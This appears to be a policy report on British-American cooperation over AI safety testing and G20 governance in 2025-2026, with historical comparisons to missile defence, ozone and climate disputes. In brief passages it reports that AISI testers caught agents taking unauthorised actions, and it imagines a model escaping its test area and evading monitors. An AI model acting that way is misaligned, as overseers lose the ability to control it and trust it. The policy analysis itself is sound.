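| 12–30 June 2026 | British ministers had not yet returned to talk of catastrophe | Washington cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models |
| 1 September 2026 | Trump had not yet called the danger a hoax | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test |
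| 10–24 September 2026 | Trump dismissed the warnings, and Burnham called for global standards | Burnham announced a defence partnership, and news of the request about AISI came out |
| 11–12 October 2026 | Trump retracted nothing, and Narayan promised to legislate where necessary | Washington let companies share models with AISI again |
| 30 November–5 December 2026 | Burnham warned of a tipping point | The Americans briefed Britain about weaknesses in cryptography |

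Harsh rhetoric does not appear to have caused the damage to cooperation. The tests continued in 2025 despite it, and both losses of access in 2026 began before Trump called the danger a hoax.

Interests explain the disputes better. Both disputes involved models that are unusually good at finding software flaws, and in both, American officials talked about protecting American systems or keeping the models from foreigners. They also restricted American customers. But security alone can't easily explain why the June order spared OpenAI, and the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's blacklisting. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, linked the order to the Pentagon dispute in a post on X, although the administration said the two were unrelated.

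The argument that leaders' rhetoric has little effect on cooperation rests mainly on October and December, when Washington gave Britain something valuable despite an open disagreement about global rules. It fits the hoax posts especially well, since they seem to have changed nothing that the two governments were doing together on hacking or intelligence.

Trump's other theme, that "globalist" organisations should keep out of American models, may have mattered more. Kommersant set it beside the request about AISI, and the two do resemble each other, since someone who sees AISI as a foreign body inspecting American property will want Americans to go first. But that view was official policy well before September. Lutnick had told CAISI in June 2025 to resist foreign regulation, and the UN speech repeated the position to a larger audience. If the speech had turned it into a firm commitment, the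 White House would have found it harder to give way nineteen days later.

Companies responded to Washington because it asked them directly and they remembered a sudden export order. Kommersant, citing Politico, reported that they raised no objection, so British access can disappear very quickly if someone in the White House calls them.

### What nobody outside can see

All of this comes from what governments, companies or leakers chose to make public. The American tests of how well new models can hack are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Participating companies have seen the framework for the tests. Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and that the White House accepted their request to keep running comparison tests during development without interference.

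Almost nobody else has seen it. In September, groups on the left and the right asked the administration to release it, Semafor reported. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".

The secrecy makes it hard to tell how closely CAISI and AISI work together. They may be exchanging results every week under the classified programme, in which case the quarrel over Mythos 5.1 makes their cooperation look much worse than it is. They may also have stopped working together on some subjects without announcing it. Newspapers are more likely to find out about a dispute than about either of these.

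A quiet halt to cooperation would matter most in research on loss of control. Trump dismissed the subject, CAISI's instructions do not mention it, and CAISI has stopped publishing research. AISI has kept studying it, and in August its testers caught OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. If American officials have dropped their share of that work since September, the change would not be visible in the models AISI receives or the briefings GCHQ receives.

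## Has the rhetoric shaped what the two countries will sign?

What the two governments have signed or refused since 2025 has depended mostly on trade and on who may give orders to American technology companies. Leaders' language about catastrophe seems to have mattered much less. It may matter more in 2027, because Burnham's proposed agreement depends on the word "control", which Trump has repeatedly attacked.

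### Paris: one refusal, two reasons

Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty other countries signed it, including China, France and India. The statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, safe and trustworthy systems, less market concentration and better coordination of international governance.

The US government never gave a detailed public reason for not signing, so Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide. He complained about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and wanted international rules that would encourage AI rather than strangle it. A statement promising more coordinated governance was unlikely to appeal to him.

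The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but complained that it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. The Americans feared that such statements would lead to regulation, so the two governments wanted opposite things on governance. A stronger passage on national security might have suited both.

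Many people suspected that Britain had copied Washington. Starmer's spokesman denied it and said he was not aware of the American reasons. But a Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little room to do anything but follow, and that American companies might stop working with the British institute if the country looked too restrictive. Kyle's renaming of the institute three days later also fits that suspicion.

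Britain did sign separate commitments in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, which it probably would have avoided if it were only imitating the Americans. Its stated reason for the refusal is also believable, because Kyle was writing to Parliament that same month about dangers from the models themselves. Access to American models may well have made refusing easier, but there is no good evidence that it was the main reason.

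A year later the United States did sign the closing declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, along with more than eighty other countries. The declaration contained no binding commitments. Shortly before it came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told delegates that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Trump used almost the same words at the UN seven months later, in September 2026. The administration therefore already held this position when it signed in New Delhi, and was still willing to sign a sufficiently weak text.

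### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. On AI, the governments promised to conduct joint research, export data centers and models, align their policies more closely and develop standards together. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

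Under the memorandum, the two institutes would also work together to improve ways of measuring what AI models can do, study the abilities of the most advanced ones and exchange staff. This was close to what Donelan and Raimondo had promised in 2024, so the scientists lost very little when the governments began presenting the work as a way to promote secure innovation.

British preparations for the deal focused heavily on Trump's mood. *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show* (Cole, 2026) reports on a July 2025 letter in which Mandelson, then the British ambassador in Washington, advised Starmer to praise Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", his main tax and spending law, when the president visited his golf course at Turnberry in Scotland. Starmer was to lobby for the technology deal during the same visit.

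Starmer got his deal two months later. The praise may not have been the reason, because a deal that promoted exports of American data centers and models appealed to Washington anyway. Still, the episode shows that British officials thought a leader's words could affect what Trump would sign, although they had compliments in mind and not claims about AI.

In December 2025 Washington suspended the deal. Kirkwood attributes this to trade disputes over British rules that keep out some American farm products, Britain's online safety law, and its tax on digital services. The memorandum was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal that the two countries had announced that May, so disputes over trade could stop it.

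Talk of AI risk is a poor explanation for the suspension, because British ministers were not giving speeches about catastrophe in late 2025. Clark had mocked doomsday talk in March 2025, and Cooper did not make her Hiroshima comparison until July 2026.

One of the three disputes was nevertheless about how dangerous a technology is. British ministers defend the Online Safety Act as protection for children and other users, while Trump's officials see it as censorship and a burden on American companies. The two governments differ over AI in a rather similar way, with London stressing harm to the public and Washington stressing harm to its companies. But Burnham has so far only warned about AI, whereas the Online Safety Act is a law with large fines, and the Americans may well have been reacting to the law rather than to how ministers talked about it.

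The digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from Britain, so American companies pay much of it. Trump's first administration threatened tariffs over it in 2020, and his second has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes.

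The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks on the technology deal had restarted. In August, Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax, but Politico understood this to mean replacing it once there was a global solution. According to Kirkwood, the revival was still only partial by late October, the two countries had not settled the tax or online safety, and some of the promised investment had fallen through.

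The two institutes do not seem to have suffered much since Washington suspended the agreement that was supposed to bring them closer. AISI examined Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, four months after the suspension. Testing apparently did not require a signed agreement, so signing the next one may not guarantee any testing.

### Reassuring Washington

Days before Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target US technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). The diplomats still worked for Starmer's government, so they could describe Burnham's intentions but not commit him to anything.

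Reassurance was needed because Burnham had indicated that he would enforce technology rules more strictly than Starmer. It reportedly concerned American companies, so Burnham could honour it and still warn about extinction as starkly as he liked, provided that he left those companies alone.

The two governments were still quarrelling on Monday 14 September, when American diplomats called British officials to a private meeting at the US embassy in London and rebuked them, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026). The diplomats objected to the Online Safety Act, a plan to ban under-16s from social media, and a plan to make public broadcasters more prominent online. Trump posted about the AI "hoax" the same day. If his officials had thought British talk of AI risk was a serious problem, the meeting was an obvious opportunity to say so, but the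 complaints that became public were about media law.

A week later, on the eve of the UN speeches, Burnham offered Washington his own reassurance. He told reporters that he did not want to become a "doom-monger" and would tell Trump that Britain planned a measured approach, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also pointed out that Trump had acknowledged some of AI's risks. *Britain's Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at UN* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that he was looking for "common ground" with Trump, who had called him "a nice guy" but "unfortunately" a liberal.

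This was sensible diplomacy and some evidence that Britain adjusts its tone for an American audience. But the adjustment was small. The next day Burnham called for a single set of global standards, the part of his message Trump was most likely to dislike.

### The proposal Britain did not join

Germany, Canada and Ireland were among the countries that backed the Norwegian and Finnish proposal for global AI rules. Britain did not join them, and Darren Jones thought this was partly to protect AISI's special access to American models.

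Jones had sat in Starmer's cabinet and knew how such decisions are made, but he had left the government by then and was offering an interpretation. His interpretation fits the circumstances well, because the White House was then asking American companies to keep new models from AISI, and Burnham was about to meet Trump for the first time. Germany, Canada and Ireland had much less to lose because none of them had early access to Mythos, as AISI did.

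Burnham may have had other motives. According to Hits Radio, he said Britain's plan for the G20 would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", such as Norway's. A government that hopes to act as an "honest broker" may prefer not to join one camp a year before the negotiation, and it may also want the credit for itself.

The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that Britain would stay out in September 2026. They differ on what Britain would do if Norway's group produces a finished text. A broker could endorse the text or build it into the G20 agreement, whereas a government worried mainly about access would do neither for as long as Washington objected.

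Either way, Burnham was willing to say something Trump would dislike but would not sign it, possibly because Britain feared losing access.

### What Washington signed with Beijing

Three days after Trump told the UN that he rejected global control of AI, his government announced an agreement with China on AI. The White House published it late on 25 September, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. The two countries would set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on "risks and benefits", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They would also open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Treasury Secretary Bessent had worked on the channel in talks the weekend before.

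CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments had confirmed the plan. Nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model escaped its test area and attacked a Chinese company, the channel would help only if someone in Washington knew about the attack and was willing to tell Beijing.

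Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

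The Chinese account was less specific. China's foreign ministry said Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry said Trump called for cooperation, but it did not describe any safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So the evidence for the promise about military decisions is mainly Bessent's word, and the phrase "major military actions" leaves much open to dispute.

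Rivalry did not prevent any of this. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. In the same month, the United States joined eight partners in an accord to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

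Trump's government accepts some agreements about AI, including some about its risks. It has accepted promises between governments about incidents, weapons and supply chains. None of those promises creates an international body, lets foreigners inspect an American laboratory or limits what an American company may build. Eleven days after his "hoax" posts, Trump still agreed to a dialogue on the risks of "super intelligence".

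This is only partly encouraging for Burnham. China has its own advanced models, and an accident or a misunderstanding with China could lead to a war. America therefore has strong reasons to talk to Beijing that do not apply to London. It is also much easier for two governments to agree to set up a channel than for the whole G20 to agree on a text.

### The Manchester Compact

The Prime Minister's Office set out the four "guardrails" of the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026, a year before the G20's Manchester summit. They are general aims, and the office did not say which would bind companies or how anyone would enforce them.

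| Guardrail | What Washington has already accepted | Likely American objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Research on controlling AI systems, and human involvement in major military decisions | Trump treats "control" of AI as something foreigners want to do to America |
| Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Reporting of security incidents by American developers, and an incident channel with China | Washington keeps its own testing framework secret |
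| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Voluntary tests by CAISI | The experts might be foreign, and might see new models before Washington has finished with them |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Export restrictions and tests of hacking ability | Few in principle, though Washington may want to choose the bad actors itself |

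The first guardrail is the hardest to meet, because AISI's directors had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to guarantee it. A strict reading would rule out every frontier model on the market, including those the British government uses. Burnham presumably means something weaker, such as good monitoring and a reliable way to switch a system off, but the negotiators will have to specify what the guardrail requires.

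The second guardrail looks the most achievable, because Washington already accepts some incident reporting. In a joint text, the G20 could ask countries to use the same definition of an incident and the same reporting form. That would be useful even if each government kept most reports to itself, because officials could at least tell whether they were talking about the same kind of event.

AISI's promised standards are due before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, after which Britain takes over the presidency. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, Britain's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four guardrails. Burnham would then have about eleven months to turn this into a text leaders can sign. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*,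 Barker (2026) warned that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

He has also gone to the companies directly. Two days before announcing the guardrails, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. If the companies adopted AISI's standards voluntarily, the Compact could have some effect even if the US did not sign it. But in September the White House got the same companies to stop sharing new models with AISI just by asking, so it could probably discourage them from following a British standard too.

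Enikos reports that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown's example shows what a British chair can do, but he had two large advantages. The disaster had already happened, and the United States wanted a joint response. Burnham has neither advantage, because he is asking countries to act before a disaster and the United States does not want global rules.

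Brown's summit also created a new body, the Financial Stability Board, to monitor the world's financial system. A close copy of that success would include a new oversight body, which Washington has told the G20 not to create.

### The American answer so far

Washington does not seem to have replied publicly to the Compact by 5 December, but it had made its general position clear before Burnham announced any guardrails. On 1 September, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). The same day, at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, American officials urged G20 commerce ministers to avoid creating new rules for the technology (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026).

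Those requests came almost two weeks before the hoax posts and three weeks before Burnham's UN speech, so neither man's words that month can have caused them. A conservative American commentary, WCBM's *President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20* (2026), celebrated a victory in its headline a week after the ministers met, but it is partisan and little help in judging whether other governments had given anything up.

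Trump spoke about AI again at APEC on 19 November, calling it "almost completely good" but saying it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He acknowledged more risk than when he had called the dangers a hoax, though he still did not say humanity was at risk. He then said the United States opposed a certain kind of regulation and would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI.

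Reports disagree about which kind of regulation Trump opposed at APEC. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), relying on the White House press pool, quotes him as opposing "robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) quotes him, in Turkish, as opposing "globalist regulation". "Globalist" seems more likely, because he used the word at the UN and a listener in a noisy room could confuse the two.

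The difference matters for the Compact. A president who opposes robust regulation could accept a weak international text, while one who opposes globalist regulation might reject even a weak text because of its origin, yet tolerate fairly strict rules made in Washington. Trump fits the second description a little better, since his government imposed a severe export order on Anthropic in June and in September asked the G20 to build nothing. But he signed an international text in New Delhi, so he does not reject them all.

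Trump's officials may not all want the same thing. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy while it struggled with divisions at home. Bessent, who worked on the incident channel with China, would probably be more sympathetic to the Compact than Lutnick at the Commerce Department. Britain has some choice about which of them to approach, because finance ministers have their own series of G20 meetings.

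The Miami summit has not yet happened, but Britain will learn something about Washington's position on AI from even a short closing text. A sentence welcoming AISI's standards "for discussion" would suggest that Washington is willing to negotiate. If the text instead rejected new oversight bodies, Britain would find that harder to work around because it would have signed the text too.

### Three kinds of text

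Burnham could go ahead without the United States. The Greek summary calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", and Norway's initiative shows that more than twenty countries are already willing. The G20 set a precedent in 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and other members issued a declaration anyway.

A text like that could be quite strong, and its signatories could still regulate what American companies sell in their countries. But it would leave out the country where most frontier models are built. If China signed, Washington might also see the text as proof that global rules are a way for others to restrain America. Xi has called for shared governance rules and technical standards since at least July, and his line about keeping AI under human control is almost the same as Burnham's. Britain would host the agreement while depending on American companies for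 AISI's work. It stayed out of the Norwegian initiative, so it would probably choose this only as a last resort.

A weak text that the US signs is easier to imagine, because the New Delhi declaration was one. The G20 could agree that AI should be safe, that people should remain responsible for it and that innovation matters. Critics would fairly say that this changes nothing immediately. Defenders could answer that governments often start with vague principles and that a signed text gives campaigners something to quote. Such a text would have some value, but probably not enough to justify eleven months of a prime minister's attention.

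The third possibility is a technical text that avoids the disputed words. It could define a serious AI incident, describe how to test whether a model evades its monitors, and set out what an evaluator needs to see before a release. Engineers could use it without agreeing on the chance of extinction. It also fits CAISI's duty to ensure that America leads on international AI standards, which American officials can hardly do without taking part.

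Technical standards can have political consequences, however. Once a standard exists, a parliament can pass a law requiring companies to meet it, and most of those companies would be American. CAISI's staff have orders to guard against that. They might take part to keep the standards loose, and Britain would then have to decide how much it was willing to concede to get them to sign.

The wording may be the easiest problem to solve. The US and China have already agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and Britain could do the same. If an agreement said "Humans must remain responsible for super intelligence", Trump's officials and most researchers could each interpret the term in their own way. Such ambiguity has helped diplomats before, although it would be an odd basis for a technical standard.

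If the two countries reach an agreement, it seems most likely to be a technical text with a vague declaration on top. Trump's language would shape it mainly by keeping out the words "control" and "global" and any new institution. His officials had asked for no new institution before he first used the word "hoax", so the lack of one would not be good evidence that the rhetoric mattered. The removal of "control" from later drafts would be better evidence, especially if the Americans accepted the same safeguards under another name.

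The G20 could also split, as it did at its Hamburg summit in 2017, after Trump announced that he was leaving the Paris climate agreement. The leaders signed a single communiqué with a separate passage for the American position, and the other members declared the Paris agreement irreversible. Burnham could do the same with a paragraph on human control. Every leader would then sign the Manchester communiqué, but the United States would not endorse the part he cares about most.

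## What do earlier transatlantic disputes over technology risk show?

The UK and US governments have publicly disagreed before about how dangerous a technology was, while relying on each other for intelligence, weapons or trade. Four of these disputes concerned missile defence, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, climate change, and Chinese equipment in mobile phone networks. The governments have since declassified records of what leaders and officials said in private about the two oldest disputes. Similar records about AI probably won't be public for decades.

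### Missile defence, 1983 to 1985

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete", without having consulted any ally. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", was a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from the ground and from space.

Reagan thought it was wrong to rely forever on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, thought this threat had kept the peace in Europe for forty years and that a missile shield might upset it. The Soviet Union might build more missiles to overwhelm the shield, or attack before the Americans had finished it. Britain also worried that if the Soviets copied the shield, its own small nuclear force might no longer get through.

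The two leaders discussed this at Camp David on 22 December 1984. According to the White House's *Thatcher-Reagan meeting at Camp David* (1984), Thatcher said she personally "had some doubts" about whether the system would work. Even if it stopped 95% of the missiles, she said, the rest would kill over 60 million people. The British account, No.10's *Record of a Meeting between the Prime Minister and President Reagan* (1984), also records her objection that any such system would have to fire automatically, which would make a crisis harder to manage.

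She did not want the public to hear any of this. She told Reagan it was important to "work out privately what we will say publicly", and their staffs drafted a statement over lunch. It made four points:

1. The West wanted a military balance with the Soviet Union, not superiority.
2. Because of existing treaties, any deployment of SDI would be a matter for negotiation.
3. The aim was to strengthen deterrence, not to undercut it.
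4. Talks with Moscow should seek security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides.

Reagan agreed and said he hoped the points would end reports of a disagreement. Hansard's *President Reagan*, part of Parliament's official record, shows that Thatcher then presented the points to the House of Commons.

Neither leader had to change their mind about the danger. Thatcher already supported research, partly because the Soviets were doing it too, and the four points left the harder question of deployment for later. Charles Powell, one of her private secretaries, had written in a draft that SDI "at present is solely a research programme", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Camp David Declaration* (1984).

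It was fairly easy to leave deployment for later because there was nothing yet to deploy. Days after Reagan's speech, British defence officials had estimated that it would take at least ten years to work out what such a system required and at least another twenty to build it, according to The Space Review's *The secret history of Britain's involvement in the Strategic Defense Initiative*.

The agreed language soon came under strain. On 14 March 1985 Thatcher told Parliament in a written answer that the American research was "clearly necessary in order to balance Soviet efforts" (Hansard, 1985). The next day her foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, warned in a speech that SDI might become "a new Maginot Line", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. *Nuclear Divergence between Britain and the United States*, a history based on declassified files from both countries,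 describes how the speech angered the Reagan administration. Thatcher agreed with much of the speech but thought Howe had been too blunt.

SDI mattered a great deal to Reagan personally, so if public criticism damaged cooperation, it would probably have done so here. In July Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, told Thatcher that he wanted "a special role" for Britain in the research, and on 6 December the two governments signed a memorandum on British participation. Thatcher had wanted a guaranteed share of the work for Britain, which the memorandum did not provide. Howe's speech is probably not the reason, since Weinberger made his offer four months after it.

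Both governments had strong reasons to keep working together. Reagan wanted British participation because it would make SDI more respectable in the rest of Europe. Britain wanted research contracts and was buying its new Trident missiles from the United States. It also relied on American spy satellites, and The Space Review reports that senior British officials feared losing some or all of that intelligence if they opposed SDI. Ministers who worry in 2026 about AISI's access to American models have a similar problem.

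Historians disagree about how sceptical Thatcher was. Bateman (2019), in *Revisiting the British reaction to Reagan's Star Wars*, writes that her government supported SDI publicly but doubted it privately. The Space Review stresses that Thatcher repeatedly overruled ministers who wanted to restrain the programme. Owen (2016), in *Thatcher kept FCO officials in the dark over Reagan security briefing*, reports that her office also kept Foreign Office officials out of an American briefing on it. But *Nuclear Divergence* puts her close to her ministries' view on a central issue, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned missile defences in space. These accounts are mostly consistent if she wanted the research, feared what deployment would do to the treaty, and grew more favourable to the programme as American officers briefed her.

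The four points had a mixed record. In 1985 the administration began arguing for a looser reading of the treaty that would let it test new kinds of weapon. *Nuclear Divergence between Britain and the United States* concludes that Washington did not keep to the points as Britain had hoped, but that Britain and the US Congress helped hold it to the stricter reading. Congress probably mattered more, because it could cut the programme's funding and did. Still, the points helped British officials object, because they could cite the president's own promise and not just their own opinion.

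The promise did not last forever. In 1996 a member of the House of Lords asked whether Washington had dropped the four points, and a minister answered only that they had related to "the then" SDI (Hansard, 1996).

The Americans did care about what Britain said in public. They accused the Soviets of breaking the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but British experts thought the evidence was inconclusive. In October 1985 George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told a senior British diplomat that whatever the British thought privately, "there should be no public divergence of view". Michael Heseltine, Britain's defence secretary, suspected that the accusation was a pretext for deploying missile defences. He may have been right about the motive, but the accusation was correct, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989.

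Britain eventually used the agreement on missile defence research to check that its own missiles could get past such defences. In a secret project called Zodiac Beauchamp, it used sensors launched through the SDI programme to test the decoys that its missiles would release. The sensors could not tell the decoys from the warheads.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

In 1974 scientists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States, this time more alarmed than Britain, banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Britain and its partners in the European Community agreed only to milder limits in 1980.

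The two countries' scientists also disagreed at first. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) has a section on the differences between American and British conclusions. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, which American satellite data confirmed. This was some of the best evidence for controls that the British government was resisting.

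When formal negotiations began in December 1986, the United States aimed to freeze emissions and then phase out nearly all of them. The European Community first offered a 20% cut within six years of the treaty taking effect, according to the State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987). In March 1987 a British minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that CFCs "have the potential to deplete the ozone layer" and pointed to the 1980 limits (Hansard (1987)). His statement was accurate but showed little urgency.

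Reagan's government was itself badly divided. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers, shows that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led a group of officials who questioned the science and the cost of controls. A sceptic on the White House staff complained that the administration might find itself in "the unusual position of being allied with Germany's Green Party".

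The president's economists did a lot to settle the argument. In May 1987 his Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times its costs. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worth the money. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency both supported.

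The economists' study was probably not the only reason. Shultz had lobbied hard for a strong treaty. American officials also expected that, without one, the courts would force the government to restrict CFCs at home. That would hurt American companies but not their foreign competitors, so even people who disliked regulation had a reason to support an international rule.

Reagan's decision was the most important step towards the treaty, but he gave no speech about it and the White House deliberately did not publicise it. His public language therefore cannot have changed the other governments' minds. A better explanation is what American negotiators were now authorised to demand.

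Companies mattered at least as much as governments. The chemical industry fought regulation until 1986, when DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, said it would support an international cap on the growth of emissions (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Many observers suspected that DuPont expected to have replacements before its rivals did. The Rapid Transition Alliance probably overstates DuPont's readiness when it says the company had already developed alternatives by then. According to Falkner, DuPont revived its research only in 1986, and in 1988 the industry did not expect to sell one of the main replacements before 1993.

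On 16 September 1987 Britain, the United States and more than twenty other parties signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Europeans had first offered a 20% cut, while the Americans had wanted to eliminate CFCs almost entirely. Britain had spent months arguing for weaker terms, and in October a British minister told Parliament that the country had "played a full part" in the negotiation.

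Thatcher's own language changed a year later. On 27 September 1988 she told the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, that humanity might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". Six days later, according to Hansard (1988), her government said the world must cut CFC emissions by at least 85% and published a new report from its scientific advisers. By November 1989 Britain wanted to end CFC use by 2000, according to Hansard (1989). In June 1990 Thatcher opened a conference in London to strengthen the protocol, and said in her *Speech to Ozone Layer Conference* that Britain had been among the nations "at the forefront" of efforts to save the ozone layer.

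Britain signed the Montreal Protocol long before Margaret Thatcher sounded alarmed about ozone loss, so her alarm cannot explain why it joined. Her speeches may well have helped to strengthen the treaty afterwards, since a prime minister who trained as a chemist and usually disliked regulation was a persuasive advocate. But the science also improved in that period, and companies gained new commercial interests. ICI, Britain's largest chemical company, had invested in replacements that did not harm ozone, while the American company DuPont was also expanding production of cheaper interim chemicals that did some harm. In the early 1990s most European governments pressed for an early end to some of the interim chemicals, and the United States was more reluctant. This nearly reversed the two sides' earlier positions, and in each case the government's level of concern matched its companies' commercial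 interests.

Scholars still disagree about which cause mattered most. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) credits a network of scientists and officials who persuaded the American government and DuPont, which changed the choices facing everyone else. Maxwell (1997) thinks the participants told oversimplified stories, with diplomats crediting a new environmental consciousness. Dialogue Earth doubts that public opinion had much effect, because ozone ranked only fourteenth in an American poll taken just after the signing.

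Rowlands argues in *International Regime Formation* that an agreement of this type needs scientific consensus, costs that each country can bear, and terms that rich and poor countries both think fair. Energetic politicians and public pressure can speed it up, but they are not necessary. If he is right, Thatcher's speeches in 1988 helped because the other conditions were already starting to be met, and the same speeches in 1980 would probably have achieved little.

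### Climate change, from 2017

Donald Trump had called global warming a hoax for years before he used the word about AI. In 2012 he wrote on Twitter that the Chinese had invented the concept to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. On 1 June 2017 he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for cutting emissions. But this time he said that the deal was unfair to American workers and too lenient on China, not that climate change was unreal.

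Britain took the opposite view of the danger. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with almost no opposition, and in 2019 Britain became the first major economy to set a legally binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. Its interests made this easier, since coal's share of its electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to about 2% in 2020, whereas Trump had promised to revive American coal mining.

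Theresa May, then prime minister, expressed her disagreement cautiously. On the day of Trump's announcement, France, Germany and Italy issued a joint statement saying that the agreement could not be renegotiated. May did not sign the statement. Her office said she had told Trump by telephone that she was disappointed, and her opponents accused her of weakness. Britain was leaving the European Union and wanted a trade deal with Washington. Burnham's decision in 2026 to stay out of the Norwegian and Finnish proposal on AI looks rather similar, because both leaders kept the British policy but did not join a group criticising the president.

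Some scientific cooperation grew after Trump's announcement. Eleven months later, in April 2018, the two countries' research funding agencies launched a joint study of the Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica, whose collapse would raise sea levels around the world. It was their largest joint project on the continent since the 1940s. The American agency, the National Science Foundation, gets its money from Congress and chooses projects largely on the advice of other scientists, so the president's opinion of climate change did not have to affect the decision.

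Trump did cut money he controlled more directly. He withheld the remaining $2 billion of a $3 billion American pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and his administration stopped contributing to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. It also ended a NASA programme for tracking carbon, but Congress restored the money and refused many of the deeper research cuts he asked for.

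Trump did more damage in his second term. In February 2025 his administration stopped American government scientists from attending an IPCC meeting in China, and in January 2026 he ordered the United States to leave both the panel and the treaty that underlies the Paris Agreement. His language had hardly changed, since he had been calling climate change a hoax for well over a decade. The main difference was that he now had more loyal officials and a more obedient Congress.

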